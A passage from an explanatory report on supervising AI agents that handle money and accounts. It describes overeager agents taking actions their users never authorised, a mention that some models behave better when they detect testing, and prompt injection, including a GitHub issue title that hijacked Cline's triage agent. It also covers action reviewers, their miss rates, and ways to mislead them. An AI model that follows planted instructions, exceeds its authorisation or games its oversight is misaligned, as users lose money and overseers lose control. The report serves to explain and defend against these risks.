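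An attacker can reach many users at once through a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with a product before customers install it. This happened to users of Cline, an AI coding assistant, in early 2026, according to an analysis by the security firm grith.ai, reported by Krebs on Security.

Cline's developers used an AI agent to sort incoming problem reports, which any user of the code-sharing site GitHub could submit. On January 28 an attacker submitted a report with an instruction hidden in its title, and the agent followed it. The attacker then exploited several other weaknesses to get a malicious package into an official Cline update. The update put OpenClaw, with full system access, on thousands of computers whose owners had never agreed to install it.

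Grith.ai compares this to the confused deputy problem. The developers had given Cline authority to act for them, and Cline passed it to a second agent they had never evaluated. The developers had not been careless, since installing official updates is normally good security practice. The unwanted program was a legitimate product, which makes it harder for security software to classify than ordinary malware. Krebs on Security describes no thefts through the unwanted copies, so the known damage is limited to unauthorized access.

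Shared routines carry a similar risk. OpenClaw users can download other people's skills from ClawHub, a public collection, and O'Reilly showed in an experiment how easily an attacker could spread a malicious one there. A bookkeeper who downloads an invoice routine is letting a stranger write her agent's standing instructions. She could record her own in ten minutes and know what is in it.

### A provider that earns from the agent's choices

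The provider can influence the agent without breaking into it. Two weeks after Muse's launch, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told developers that the company would "profit by taking a small fee from transactions". Walmart, Best Buy, Sephora and Expedia had signed up. Azhar (2026), in *Your agent, whose interests?*, argues that "the butler's loyalty can't be in two places" and therefore calls the fee a big problem.

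When a user asks the agent to choose among offers, a provider that earns money from only some of them has a motive to favour those. It also has the means, because it trains the agent and decides how the agent ranks offers. The user will have trouble noticing, because they never see many of the offers.

Azhar buys flights directly from airlines and usually books hotels through Hotels.com, and asks how Meta's arrangement with Expedia will affect those habits. Flights are the better example, because Expedia owns Hotels.com. Suppose a ticket costs £200 through Expedia and £190 from the airline, and Meta's fee is 2%. If Muse picks the Expedia ticket, Meta earns £4 and the traveller pays £10 more than necessary, whereas Meta earns nothing if Muse picks the airline's ticket.

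The strength of the motive depends on how Meta sets the fee. If every shop paid the same percentage, Meta would gain nothing by favouring one over another at the same price, though it would still earn more from more expensive goods. The motive is strongest where some sellers pay and others don't. Amazon has blocked Muse, so a user who asks for the best price may get the best price outside Amazon. The block is unrelated to Meta's fee. Azhar thinks Amazon imposed it to protect its own advertising business.

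*Get An Agent Who Works For You* (Battelle, 2026) makes a broader argument based on the history of Meta, Google, Amazon and Apple. These companies turn people's attention, purchases or device use into advertising products, and Battelle expects their agents to serve the same business. Meta had already moved in that direction with its earlier chatbot. In October 2025, Fortune (2025) described a change to Meta's services as the first large-scale step towards making AI chats part of its core advertising business.

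In *Introducing Muse* (2026), Meta promises that users keep control of the agent and choose "how much access it gets". Azhar says Meta has also promised a "Confidential VM", a virtual machine that even Zuckerberg couldn't look into. Muse launched without advertising, and Axios reports that Meta sells subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month, which help cover its computing costs.

These are useful promises about privacy, but they don't address Azhar's objection. A user can decide which accounts Muse may read and still not know why it recommended one hotel over another. A sealed virtual machine keeps Meta's staff out of the user's data, but the model inside it is still Meta's. The subscriptions are a better answer, since a company that earns enough from its users needs less money from shops. But most people will use the free version, and Meta is also taking the fee.

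A human agent in this position would have legal duties. The Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, which presents a report by Sally Hubbard, notes that estate agents and lawyers have to serve their clients, and raises the question of whether AI agents will have to do the same. The general difficulty, which economists call the principal–agent problem, is that one party acts for another but has interests of its own. *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* (Stocker and Lehr, 2025) applies this idea to AI agents. A more capable model wouldn't solve the problem, because it could also be better at serving its maker.

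Agent memory makes this conflict worse. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2026) notes that an agent can compare prices with what it has learned about how much a user is willing to pay. An agent working for the buyer can use this information to rule out offers that are too expensive, but a seller who has it can see how much more the buyer would pay. The institute also finds no standard way for companies to disclose such conflicts.

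Sellers have their own reasons to influence the agent. When Muse and dots reached the UK, The Media Leader's *Will Muse and Dots change shopping as we know it?* (2026) reported that advertisers were unsure how agents would process marketing material. Advertisers will presumably try to find out, and some will write material for the agent rather than its owner.

One proposed remedy is an agent that the user controls. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) contrasts agents that serve a platform with "agent advocates" that act for the user and could cut out the intermediary. Azhar already uses a personal agent built on OpenClaw. With this kind of agent, the provider's fee no longer affects the choice of hotel, but the user becomes responsible for security. O'Reilly found hundreds of open control pages belonging to people who had taken on that responsibility.

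A conflict of interest is a reason for suspicion, but no evidence has emerged so far that Muse steers users towards shops that pay. The bookkeeper has little to fear while the agent only enters bills from suppliers she has chosen. The risk would grow if she asked it to find a cheaper supplier of printer paper. She could ask it to list every offer it considered, with prices, but the same agent would produce the list, so she would have to check a few shops herself.

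## How people and automatic checks can supervise the agent

Checking a few shops by hand is a small act of supervision, which is anything a person or program does to keep the agent's work within what its user wants. The bookkeeper can supervise her agent at four points. Before it starts, she can set rules, for example that it may open only her webmail and the accounting site. She can approve or refuse a particular action before the agent takes it. During the work, she can intervene by pausing the agent or taking over the mouse. Afterwards, she can review what it did.

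Rules enforced by software still work while the user is asleep. Compaction removed Summer Yue's typed instruction to wait for approval, but it can't add a payment function to an agent that lacks one. The user can also review the agent's actions in the morning, but any money it sent may be gone by then.

A user can't intervene while she is asleep. Even when she is awake, intervention is unreliable because an agent can act faster than a person can react. *Safety and approvals*, Mistral AI's guide to its agent Work, warns that the stop button may not halt a running action. It advises users to treat an action as done if it has already reached the outside system.

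When an agent works while its user sleeps, its requests for approval go unanswered until morning. If it asks at 2:10 a.m. whether it may pay a new supplier, the software has to treat the lack of a reply as either consent or refusal. Refusal is much safer. The agent leaves that payment for the morning and goes on to the next invoice. This works well for two questions a night, but an agent that needed approval for every click would make no progress until the user woke up.

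Makers therefore increasingly use an action reviewer, a separate automated check that allows, blocks or escalates an agent's proposed actions in the user's place. It can run at any hour, and the available evidence suggests that it also checks actions more carefully than a person who has been clicking "Allow" for an hour.

### Approval fatigue

If entering one invoice takes ten actions, thirty invoices take 300. At five seconds per approval, the bookkeeper would spend 25 minutes approving each night's work. She would probably stop reading the requests long before the end, a loss of attention called approval fatigue.

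The best figures on how often users approve an agent's requests come from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, which used to ask by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the rate at 97%. Most requests are harmless and a careful person would approve them too, so these rates don't prove that users were careless.

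To find out whether people were reading the requests, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. If each invoice took ten actions, the bookkeeper would reach her fiftieth request on the fifth invoice.

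The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so they may have been less careful than a bookkeeper handling her company's money. She would also find "Pay £12,400 to a new account" easier to understand than a line of code. The artificial conditions are less likely to explain the decline within a session, because they were the same for early and late requests.

It also fits older research on habituation, the tendency to respond less to something the more often it appears. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), Bonnie Anderson and colleagues scanned people's brains while repeatedly showing them computer security warnings. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply by the second viewing and kept falling. Warnings that changed their appearance held people's attention better.

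People do heed some warnings, though. Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt analysed more than 25 million browser warnings in *Alice in Warningland* (2013). Users clicked through about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings, but 70% of Chrome's warnings about faulty security certificates. Whether people heed a warning therefore depends largely on what it is about and how the browser presents it.

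Claude Code's users also treat requests differently depending on the type, rejecting only 3% of requests for a single action but 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting, according to Anthropic. Some of those rejections must be matters of taste, since a programmer can dislike a safe plan, but people evidently do read the plans. The bookkeeper is likely to supervise better by reading the routine once and the list of payments each morning than by approving 300 clicks.

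Frequent requests can also lead people to turn off supervision. About 62% of Claude Code's users had at some point bypassed permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for system commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority had allowed every command that began with the word "python", which covers almost anything a program can do.

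Experienced users supervise differently from new ones. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupted it rose from 5% to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. The bookkeeper can turn off approvals at night, but she won't be there to interrupt the agent.

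### How an action reviewer decides

Suppose the agent, at work at two in the morning, tries to replace a supplier's bank details with a number from an invoice. A reviewer built like the one in Claude Code would handle it roughly as follows:

1. Fixed rules let through actions that can't change anything, such as opening a bill to read it. Changing bank details isn't one of these, so the proposal goes to the reviewer.
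2. A model makes a fast yes-or-no judgement, tuned to block when in doubt.
3. If it blocks, the model looks at the same material again and reasons through it. It compares the proposal with its rules and with what the user asked for. She asked the agent to enter new bills, which doesn't authorise it to redirect a supplier's money.
4. The agent gets the refusal with a reason, and has to find a safer way or leave the item.
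5. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in total, the software stops the agent and asks the user. If there is no way to ask, it ends the run.

The last step matters for overnight work. If a run ends at 2:15, most of the invoices won't be entered, which is annoying but easy to notice.

A reviewer needs to be separate from the agent. Trębacz and colleagues explain that trying to finish the job puts pressure on the agent to treat an approval boundary as one more obstacle, whereas the reviewer only has to decide whether a proposed action should run. Anthropic also hides the agent's messages from the reviewer, so the agent can't argue that the user "implicitly approved" something. It hides what the agent has read as well, which keeps an attacker's text away from the reviewer.

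Hiding possibly hostile material from a reviewer works better when the agent types commands than when it controls a screen. A reviewer can tell that a command to send a file to a strange web address is suspicious without knowing what prompted it. But the reviewer can't judge a click at a point 640 pixels across and 412 down without the screenshot, which may contain the attacker's words. A reviewer for a computer-use agent therefore has to see some of the hostile material or rely on a description from the agent it is checking. A connector avoids this problem because the reviewer can understand a call such as "pay supplier 118, £1,240" on its own.

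Even then, a reviewer that can't see the invoice can't determine whether the correct amount was £1,240 or £1,420. It can assess whether the bookkeeper authorised this kind of payment, but somebody still has to check the amount against the invoice.

### Nine caught, one missed and a hundred false alarms

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. The reviewer catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly stops 1% of harmless ones. It therefore stops 9 harmful actions, misses 1, and also stops about 100 of the 9,990 harmless ones. Only 9 of its roughly 109 stops, or about one in twelve, are correct.

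This happens because harmful actions are so rare. Harmless actions outnumber them by nearly a thousand to one, so even a 1% false-alarm rate produces more false alarms than real detections. If harmful actions were ten times rarer, the same reviewer would still raise about 100 false alarms but would find just one real problem, or occasionally none.

At 300 actions a night, 10,000 actions is about 33 nights of invoices. The bookkeeper would have three false alarms each morning, which is manageable, and about one harmful action a month would get through. A company with a hundred such agents would have 300 false alarms a day, and whoever had to clear them would soon suffer from the fatigue that the reviewer was supposed to relieve.

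A reviewer can reduce false alarms by missing more dangerous actions, or the reverse. The fast first stage of Anthropic's reviewer wrongly stopped 8.5% of ordinary actions, or about 850 in 10,000. Adding the slower second stage cut this to 0.4%, or about 40 in 10,000, but let more dangerous actions through.

### Published error rates

In tests with real or invented misbehaviour by an agent, reviewers have missed from under 1% to 81% of harmful actions. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes the outside test of Claude Code's reviewer that produced the 81% figure. The test used 128 deliberately ambiguous situations from the work of running software systems.

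| Reviewer | What the test used | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's, in Codex (Trębacz and colleagues) | Invented prompt injections of three kinds | 0.7% |
| OpenAI's, in Codex (Trębacz and colleagues) | Invented cases of an overeager agent | 9.7% |
| Anthropic's first version (Anthropic) | 1,000 invented attempts to steal data | 5.7% |
| Anthropic's first version (Anthropic) | 52 real overeager actions | 17% |
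| Anthropic's later version (Anthropic) | The dangerous commands shown to 1,053 testers | 11% |
| Anthropic's later version (Anthropic) | Attacks by the firm Apollo Research, after improvements | 7% |
| Anthropic's (Machine Heart) | 128 deliberately ambiguous situations | 81% |

The 17% miss rate is the most useful of these figures for the invoice agent, because it comes from things an agent really tried to do while helping somebody. It is imprecise, though, because it is based on nine misses out of 52, which is compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A reviewer could easily make the same mistake if a user wrote "sort out the overdue bills", because it's unclear whether the user wants the agent to pay them.

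Many of the 81% never reached the reviewer. Claude Code lets its agent edit files inside the current project without review, since programmers normally keep earlier versions they can restore. The accounting equivalent would be to let an agent edit supplier records without review because the site keeps a history. Staff could restore the old bank details, but the payment would already have gone to the new ones.

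OpenAI's reviewer likewise checks only actions that cross the edge of a sandbox, an isolated area where the agent works freely. In an example based on its own staff's use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four refusals, and stopped and asked the user after the other three. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex needs a person about 200 times less often with the reviewer than with manual approval. The invoice agent would need review much more often than a programmer's agent, because every bill it saves changes a live record on someone else's site.

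Reviewers also help against planted instructions. Anthropic commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to run 72 injection scenarios ten times each, some of them on web pages that the agent operated through screenshots. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's three models with the reviewer on, but those models failed in only 0.09% of attempts without it, so the reviewer had little room to improve the result. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed 19% of the time with full access and about 6% with OpenAI's reviewer and sandbox. The results favour Anthropic, which paid for the tests, and OpenAI had updated its reviewer by the time Anthropic published them.

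Both companies warn against relying entirely on these checks. OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead its reviewer into approving commands, and Trębacz and colleagues don't expect this type of system to provide firm guarantees. It also isn't designed to catch a model that deliberately hides its purpose, and such a model could make a harmful request look ordinary.

### The controls for dots

Dots have a reviewer of this kind. OpenAI's safety page for dots describes "a separate check before dots act" and Custom Rules, which let owners set preferences for how a dot acts. The error rates in the table are for the Codex reviewer, so they are only indirect evidence about the reviewer in dots.

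A rule such as "never change a supplier's bank details" would suit the invoice work. The bookkeeper should test it with a false invoice before she relies on it, because a rule in ordinary words leaves room for interpretation. The dot might, for instance, create a second record for the same supplier with the new account number, without breaking the rule.

Owners can combine these rules with the dot's existing limits on payments and password changes, its website permissions, the live view of its computer and the Pause control. When OpenAI announced the wider release in December, it gave the example of a dot that detects a price cut on a television its owner recently bought, checks the shop's policy and starts a refund request once the owner approves. An invoice agent could likewise prepare every payment overnight and wait for its owner to approve them in the morning.

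Apps connected to ChatGPT have their own permission settings. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four levels, although dots may not apply them in exactly the same way. "Always ask" requires approval even for reading. "Allow read actions" permits reading without approval but requires it for changes. "Allow low-risk actions" also permits minor changes, but may ask for confirmation of riskier ones or refuse them. "Allow all actions" removes the approval prompts.

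None of these levels quite fits the invoice work. OpenAI's examples of actions that may need extra review include making a purchase and creating or editing a record. The agent creates or edits records thirty times a night. At the two strictest levels, it would enter no bills before morning. "Allow all actions" would let it finish but remove the extra prompt before a payment. "Allow low-risk actions" might work if OpenAI's software treats a new bill as low-risk, which she can find out only by trying it.

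Mistral AI lets users of its agent set a separate permission for each function of a connector, so "create bill" could run without asking while "pay supplier" always required approval. The user would then get a request only when the agent was about to make a payment, perhaps a few times a night.

### Activity logs

An activity log records what the agent did, and the user or an administrator can read it. The software around the agent writes this log, while the agent itself writes the morning summary. If the agent leaves out an invoice it couldn't read, or an intruder edits the agent's messages, the summary can be wrong even though the log is unchanged.

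According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, Codex's logs can include the user's requests, each decision to approve or refuse, the results of the agent's actions, and the network connections the software allowed or blocked. OpenAI's security staff use these logs alongside ordinary alerts. If an alert shows that a program on someone's laptop did something unusual, the log helps them work out why and whether the user had asked for it.

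For the bookkeeper, a log is most useful after something has gone wrong. If she finds a payment she doesn't recognise, the log can help her work out whether the agent followed an invoice, misread the routine or acted on a command from her account. But she can't spot a wrong payment from the log alone, because an entry recording that the agent typed £1,420 looks as normal as one for £1,240. She needs the invoice to know which is right.

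The accounting site's own history is a useful second record because nobody can alter it through the agent's account alone, so she should start her morning check there. A log of screenshots keeps a copy of everything the agent saw, including any message from Priya that it opened by mistake, so the company needs to decide who can read the log and how long to keep it.

### Approving every step, trusting the reviewer or withholding accounts

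The argument for having a person approve every step is that the person knows things no automatic reviewer can. The bookkeeper, for example, knows that a supplier's last delivery was faulty and that the owner has agreed to withhold payment. Anthropic concedes that switching to the reviewer is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully. But hardly anyone in the August study was approving requests carefully after the first few dozen, and at night nobody is there to approve them.

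Supporters of automatic review compare it with how well people do the same job. It caught 89% of a set of dangerous commands, compared with 13.6% for human testers, and its performance didn't fall as the session went on. Anthropic also graded real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic review. Users chose their own mode, so some of that gap may reflect different kinds of work.

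Willison accepts that automatic review is better than constantly asking a person for approval, because "confirmation fatigue is real", but points out that 11% of the dangerous actions still got through. Adding an inattentive person wouldn't help much, since the testers in the study stopped six of the 116 commands that the automatic reviewer missed.

The security expert Hed Kovetz would avoid the problem by not giving the agent sensitive accounts. In CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?*, Kovetz wants the help but doesn't trust Muse or dots with email, banking details or health records. Kovetz says the agents "could be taken advantage of" or could go beyond their users' instructions, and believes the companies rushed them out without enough security. Withholding accounts prevents the agent from misusing them even if its reviewer is poor, but without access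 to email or money, the agent can't do most of what its maker advertises.

For invoices, the bookkeeper can follow most of Kovetz's advice and still have a useful agent. She can deny it access to the bank and the mailbox and forward the attachments to it. A reviewer then checks what the agent does on the accounting site, where most mistakes are easy to correct, and she approves only the few actions that nobody can undo. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its service for developers appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent taking 300 actions a night would ask for her approval two or three times. The estimate relies on Claude's classification, and nearly half of the actions were programming, so an agent that makes payments would probably need approval more often.

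### A scheme for the nightly invoices

Suppose the bookkeeper eventually wants her agent to pay small bills from known suppliers without asking, which a dot is designed not to do. Her scheme for supervising it has five measures, which are stricter for actions that are harder to reverse.

She first tests the agent for ten working nights, letting it enter bills as drafts and prepare payments but not submit them. Each morning she compares all thirty with the invoices. She adds difficult cases, such as a duplicate, a monthly statement, a missing due date and a changed account number. The test should use the full nightly volume, because Yue's agent behaved well on a small mailbox and failed on a large one.

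Ten nights without a mistake would still leave some doubt, because an agent that gets 1% of invoices wrong has about a 5% chance of entering 300 correctly. Some models can also detect when they are being tested and may behave better during tests, which makes any kind of monitoring harder.

After the test, a person has to approve every new payee and every change to a supplier's bank details, because money sent to a fraudster's account may never come back. That person should phone the supplier on a number the company already has, not one printed on the invoice. The owner is a better approver than the bookkeeper, because a dishonest bookkeeper could invent a supplier and approve it herself.

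The spending cap is £500 for a single payment and £2,000 for a night. The bank or the accounting site has to enforce it, because the agent might not follow a limit written in its instructions. The £1,240 bill is then held until morning, as it would be if it had lost its decimal point. The nightly limit is also needed, because the £500 limit alone wouldn't stop thirty wrong payments of £400. If nobody checks the payments until the end of the month, twenty nights at the limit could still cost £40,000.

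The routine expires after three months unless she rereads and renews it. If her agent has no expiry setting, a reminder to pause the routine on that date is a poor substitute, because it works only if she acts on it.

Finally, she checks five of the thirty bills each morning, chosen at random. If only one of the thirty is wrong, she has a one-in-six chance of finding it, but she is much more likely to catch a recurring fault. If the agent misreads three bills a night, she has a 43% chance of finding at least one of them on any given morning and a 94% chance over five mornings.

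| Measure | Action it controls | Can the company undo it? | A failure it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test run | Entering bills and preparing payments | Yes, nothing has left the company | A supplier's new form, or an attack, after the test ends |
| Approval of new payees and changed bank details | Sending money to an account for the first time | Often not | A duplicate or inflated bill from an approved supplier |
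| Spending cap | Paying known suppliers | Usually, through a refund or credit | Small wrong payments that continue night after night |
| Expiry date | Repeating the routine | The routine yes, past payments only in part | A dispute that begins the week after renewal |
| Sampled review | Entering bills | Yes, if someone notices before payment | Most one-off errors |

The table omits data leaks because none of the five measures controls them. Once the agent has emailed a supplier list to a stranger, nobody can recall it, and a check the next morning would only reveal the loss. The bookkeeper has to prevent the leak by giving the agent no way to send email or open unfamiliar sites.

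Some incorrect payments would pass all of the bookkeeper's checks. Suppose an approved supplier bills £480 for work that should have cost £380. The account number is correct, the amount is below the cap, the routine is current and the agent enters the bill exactly as printed. Even if the payment is in the morning's sample, it will match the invoice. Someone would find the mistake only by comparing the bill with what the company ordered, which the bookkeeper used to do from memory as she typed.

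## What the law and regulators require

If a supplier has overcharged the company by £100, the company can ask for the money back even if an agent entered the bill. Using the agent raises four other legal questions: whether it may record the screen, whether it may enter the accounting site, who answers for its mistakes, and who checks its provider. Answering one doesn't settle the others. For example, the bookkeeper could record her screen lawfully but still break the accounting site's terms by letting the agent work there overnight.

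### Recording the screen

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs personal data in the EU, and the UK has kept a nearly identical version since leaving. Both versions place most duties on the "controller", the person or organisation that decides why and how to use the data. In the invoice example, the controller is the bookkeeper's employer. Heaton (2026), in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*, tells businesses that they are responsible for how an agent handles personal data, and that the company that built it mostly is not. The main exception is a provider that uses the data for its own purposes, such as training a model, which makes it a controller too.

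A controller needs a legal basis for what it does with the data. The company has one for the plumber's invoice because it has to keep accounts. It would struggle to find a legal basis for using Priya's message, because the GDPR forbids the use of health information unless it meets one of a short list of conditions. The company must also collect no more data than the job requires. A ten-minute demonstration with nothing else open fits that rule well, but an all-day recording made to teach the same routine would be hard to defend.

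The UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published its first report on agents in January 2026. According to Skadden's *UK Regulator to Agentic AI Developers and Deployers* (2026), the report applies existing duties, including accuracy, transparency and security, to agents. JD Supra's *The Future Of Agentic AI And Its Data Protection Implications* reports that the ICO also notes that organisations can control what an agent may do and what information it can reach. A company that gave its agent access to a whole mailbox would therefore find it hard to argue that it had no control over what was exposed.

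The GDPR doesn't apply to what a person does for purely personal or household reasons. Someone whose agent sorts family photographs needs no legal basis, even though other people appear in them. The EU's Court of Justice has kept this exemption narrow. František Ryneš, a Czech householder, put up a camera after attacks on his family home, and in 2014 the court held that the exemption didn't cover the camera because it also filmed the public street. A bookkeeper whose agent handles a company's invoices can't rely on the exemption, even if she uses her own laptop and pays for the agent herself. The agent's provider can't rely on it either, because it handles a household's data as a business.

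Other laws apply when a recording includes sound. US federal law lets people record conversations they take part in, but California and several other states require everyone's consent if the conversation is confidential. Germany makes it a crime to record private speech without permission. A screenshot of a message that has already arrived usually falls outside these laws. But the bookkeeper could break one by accident if she phones a supplier on speaker while recording her narrated demonstration. She should stop the recording before the call and explain afterwards why she called.

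Under the GDPR, employers usually can't rely on their staff's consent to recording, because consent must be freely given and employees can rarely refuse without worrying about the consequences. Employers therefore need another legal basis. They must also tell staff about the monitoring and, if it is intrusive, assess the risks first. They can record in secret only in exceptional cases, such as when they suspect a crime.

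The European Court of Human Rights set similar limits in *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017). An employer read messages that an engineer sent to a brother and a fiancée from a work account, then dismissed the engineer. The judges found that Romania's courts had failed to protect the engineer's privacy and should have examined whether the employer gave notice beforehand, how much it read, and whether it could have used a less intrusive method. US law gives employers more freedom, although New York, for one, requires written notice of electronic monitoring.

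The GDPR also restricts new uses of old data, such as judging the bookkeeper's performance from a recording she made to teach the agent.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company, are in court over whether a user's permission is enough for an AI agent to use a website that objects. Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an agent called the Assistant, which can shop for its user. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products could not enter Amazon's store, and it repeated this afterwards. Amazon could have blocked the Assistant if Comet had identified it as an agent, but Comet didn't. Amazon sued in November 2025.

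Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US hacking law from the 1980s. To win, it had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information from it, and caused at least $5,000 of losses within a year. The trial judge thought Amazon would probably succeed and on March 9 ordered Perplexity to stay out of the password-protected parts of the store. An appeals court suspended the order a week later, according to Digital Commerce 360 (2026), and cancelled it on August 4.

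Judge Milan Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, explains the decision in roughly these steps:

1. The law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or a company. The Assistant is a tool, so it can't be the one that accesses Amazon.
2. Perplexity could still be liable if it used the tool to get into Amazon's computers.
3. The Assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer, sends them to Perplexity and receives instructions in return. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly.
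4. It is therefore the user who accesses Amazon, with the Assistant's help.

The court also had to resolve any real ambiguity against liability, because the same words define a crime. It worried that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary customers criminals for helping Perplexity gain access. It also found Amazon's evidence of harm unconvincing. Amazon argued that the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method, but Smith considered this harm rather abstract. It was also unclear how far customers would hold the Assistant responsible, since they had chosen to use it. None of the security risks that Amazon's expert described involved Amazon's site, and only one involved a shopping site at all.

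Website owners object that the ruling lets an agent's maker avoid responsibility for software it largely controls. The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, supported Amazon's request for a rehearing and argued that the judges had ignored evidence of Perplexity's control, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026). The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the hacking laws, according to the institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*. Their position fits a law against break-ins better, since the customer has an account and asked for the purchase, although the trade group is right that Perplexity's servers choose the clicks.

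On September 10 the appeals court denied Amazon a rehearing and left its decision in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On September 21 Amazon filed an amended complaint in the trial court, accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. This is the latest known step in the case. The accusation could matter a good deal because the appeals judges limited their decision to the facts then before them. Constantin (2026) notes in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon now relies on contract law instead of hacking law.

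A website has a simpler argument under contract law. The user agreed to its terms when she opened the account, and if those terms forbid agents, she can't override them by giving an agent permission. The appeals court said its ruling leaves Amazon free to regulate access through its terms. Amazon used this argument when it blocked Muse in September, telling customers that access by "an unauthorized AI agent" violated its conditions of use. It also complained that Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse couldn't see passwords.

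The ruling protects the invoice agent better during the day than at night. By day, the browser on the bookkeeper's laptop contacts the accounting site, just as Comet contacts Amazon. At two in the morning, a browser on the provider's cloud machine contacts the site directly, so one of the facts the court relied on is missing. Judges might still decide that the bookkeeper is accessing the site, because she signed in and assigned the work. But the court declined to say what would happen if a maker had more control over its agent. The decision also came early in one case and binds only federal courts in the western United States. In the UK, authorisation under the Computer Misuse Act depends on whether someone entitled to control access has consented, which may give the website's objection more weight.

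The immediate danger for the company is losing its account. If an accounting site detects an agent that its terms forbid, it may lock the company out, even in the week the company files its taxes. The bookkeeper should read the site's terms before first running the agent overnight, or use a connector that the site offers for agents.

### Who answers for a mistaken purchase or payment

A company that lets software make agreements for it is generally bound by them. An AI agent can't owe anyone money itself, because the law doesn't treat it as a person. Most US states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, under which software can form a contract even if no person reviewed what it did.

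Suppose the agent orders 100 boxes of printer paper when the bookkeeper wanted ten. Under English law, the company usually has to pay for all 100 unless the seller knew the order was a mistake. Consumers in the UK and the EU can cancel most online purchases within 14 days, but companies don't have that right.

When both sides use software, it is harder to say who knew what. In 2017 a fault at the Singapore exchange Quoine led automated traders to exchange cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate, which benefited the firm B2C2. Quoine reversed the trades, and Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled in 2020 that the reversal broke its contract. Because a program has no knowledge of its own, the majority looked at what its programmer had known when writing it. That approach works less well for a learned routine, because no programmer chose the individual steps.

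UK banks must normally refund unauthorised payments, so when an agent pays someone, the bank first has to establish whether its customer authorised the payment. A bookkeeper could argue that she authorised the agent only to enter bills. The bank would answer that the order came from a session she had opened, and perhaps that she broke the bank's terms by sharing access. The bank would usually have the stronger position, but courts have yet to settle how these rules apply to an agent that exceeds its instructions.

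| What the agent does | Who is likely to bear the loss at first | How the company might recover |
|---|---|---|
| Pays a genuine supplier £124,000 instead of £1,240 | The company | Reclaim £122,760 from the supplier as a mistaken payment, unless the supplier has become insolvent |
| Pays £1,240 to a fraudster's account | The company | Ask its bank for reimbursement, and try to trace the money |
| Pays a genuine £90 bill without approval | Nobody, if the company owed the £90 | Nothing to recover, but the routine or its limits need fixing |
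| Enters £1,420 instead of £1,240 and pays nothing | Nobody yet | Correct the record before payment |

The hardest case is an agent paying a fraudster's invoice. Since October 2024, UK banks have had to reimburse consumers, charities and very small businesses tricked into making domestic bank transfers, up to £85,000 per claim. A business qualifies only if it has fewer than ten staff and a small turnover or balance sheet. The rules are based on a person being deceived, and it is unclear how they apply if the fraudster deceived only software. A bank can also refuse to reimburse a business that was grossly negligent. Banks usually warn a payer when the name on an account doesn't match, and the company could lose its refund if its agent clicks past this warning. If a warning appears, the routine should leave the payment until morning.

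American companies get less protection, because the federal rules on consumers' electronic payments don't cover business accounts. For those accounts, who bears the loss depends largely on whether the bank followed a reasonable security procedure that the company had agreed to.

The company could try to recover its loss from the agent's maker, but makers' terms usually limit their liability. UK courts can strike out unreasonable limits in standard business terms, but going to court to recover £1,240 would be slow. The EU's new product-liability law, which applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, expressly covers software. People can claim under it for injury and for certain damage to property and data, but a company couldn't use it to recover money lost in a bad transfer.

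Perplexity's defence could also cause problems for users of other agents. The company argued that the Assistant is "mere computer software" with no intention apart from what the user directs. If courts accept that argument more widely, users may find it easier to enter websites through an agent, but they may struggle to blame the maker for what the agent does there. Smith left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds, including negligence.

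### Who checks the provider

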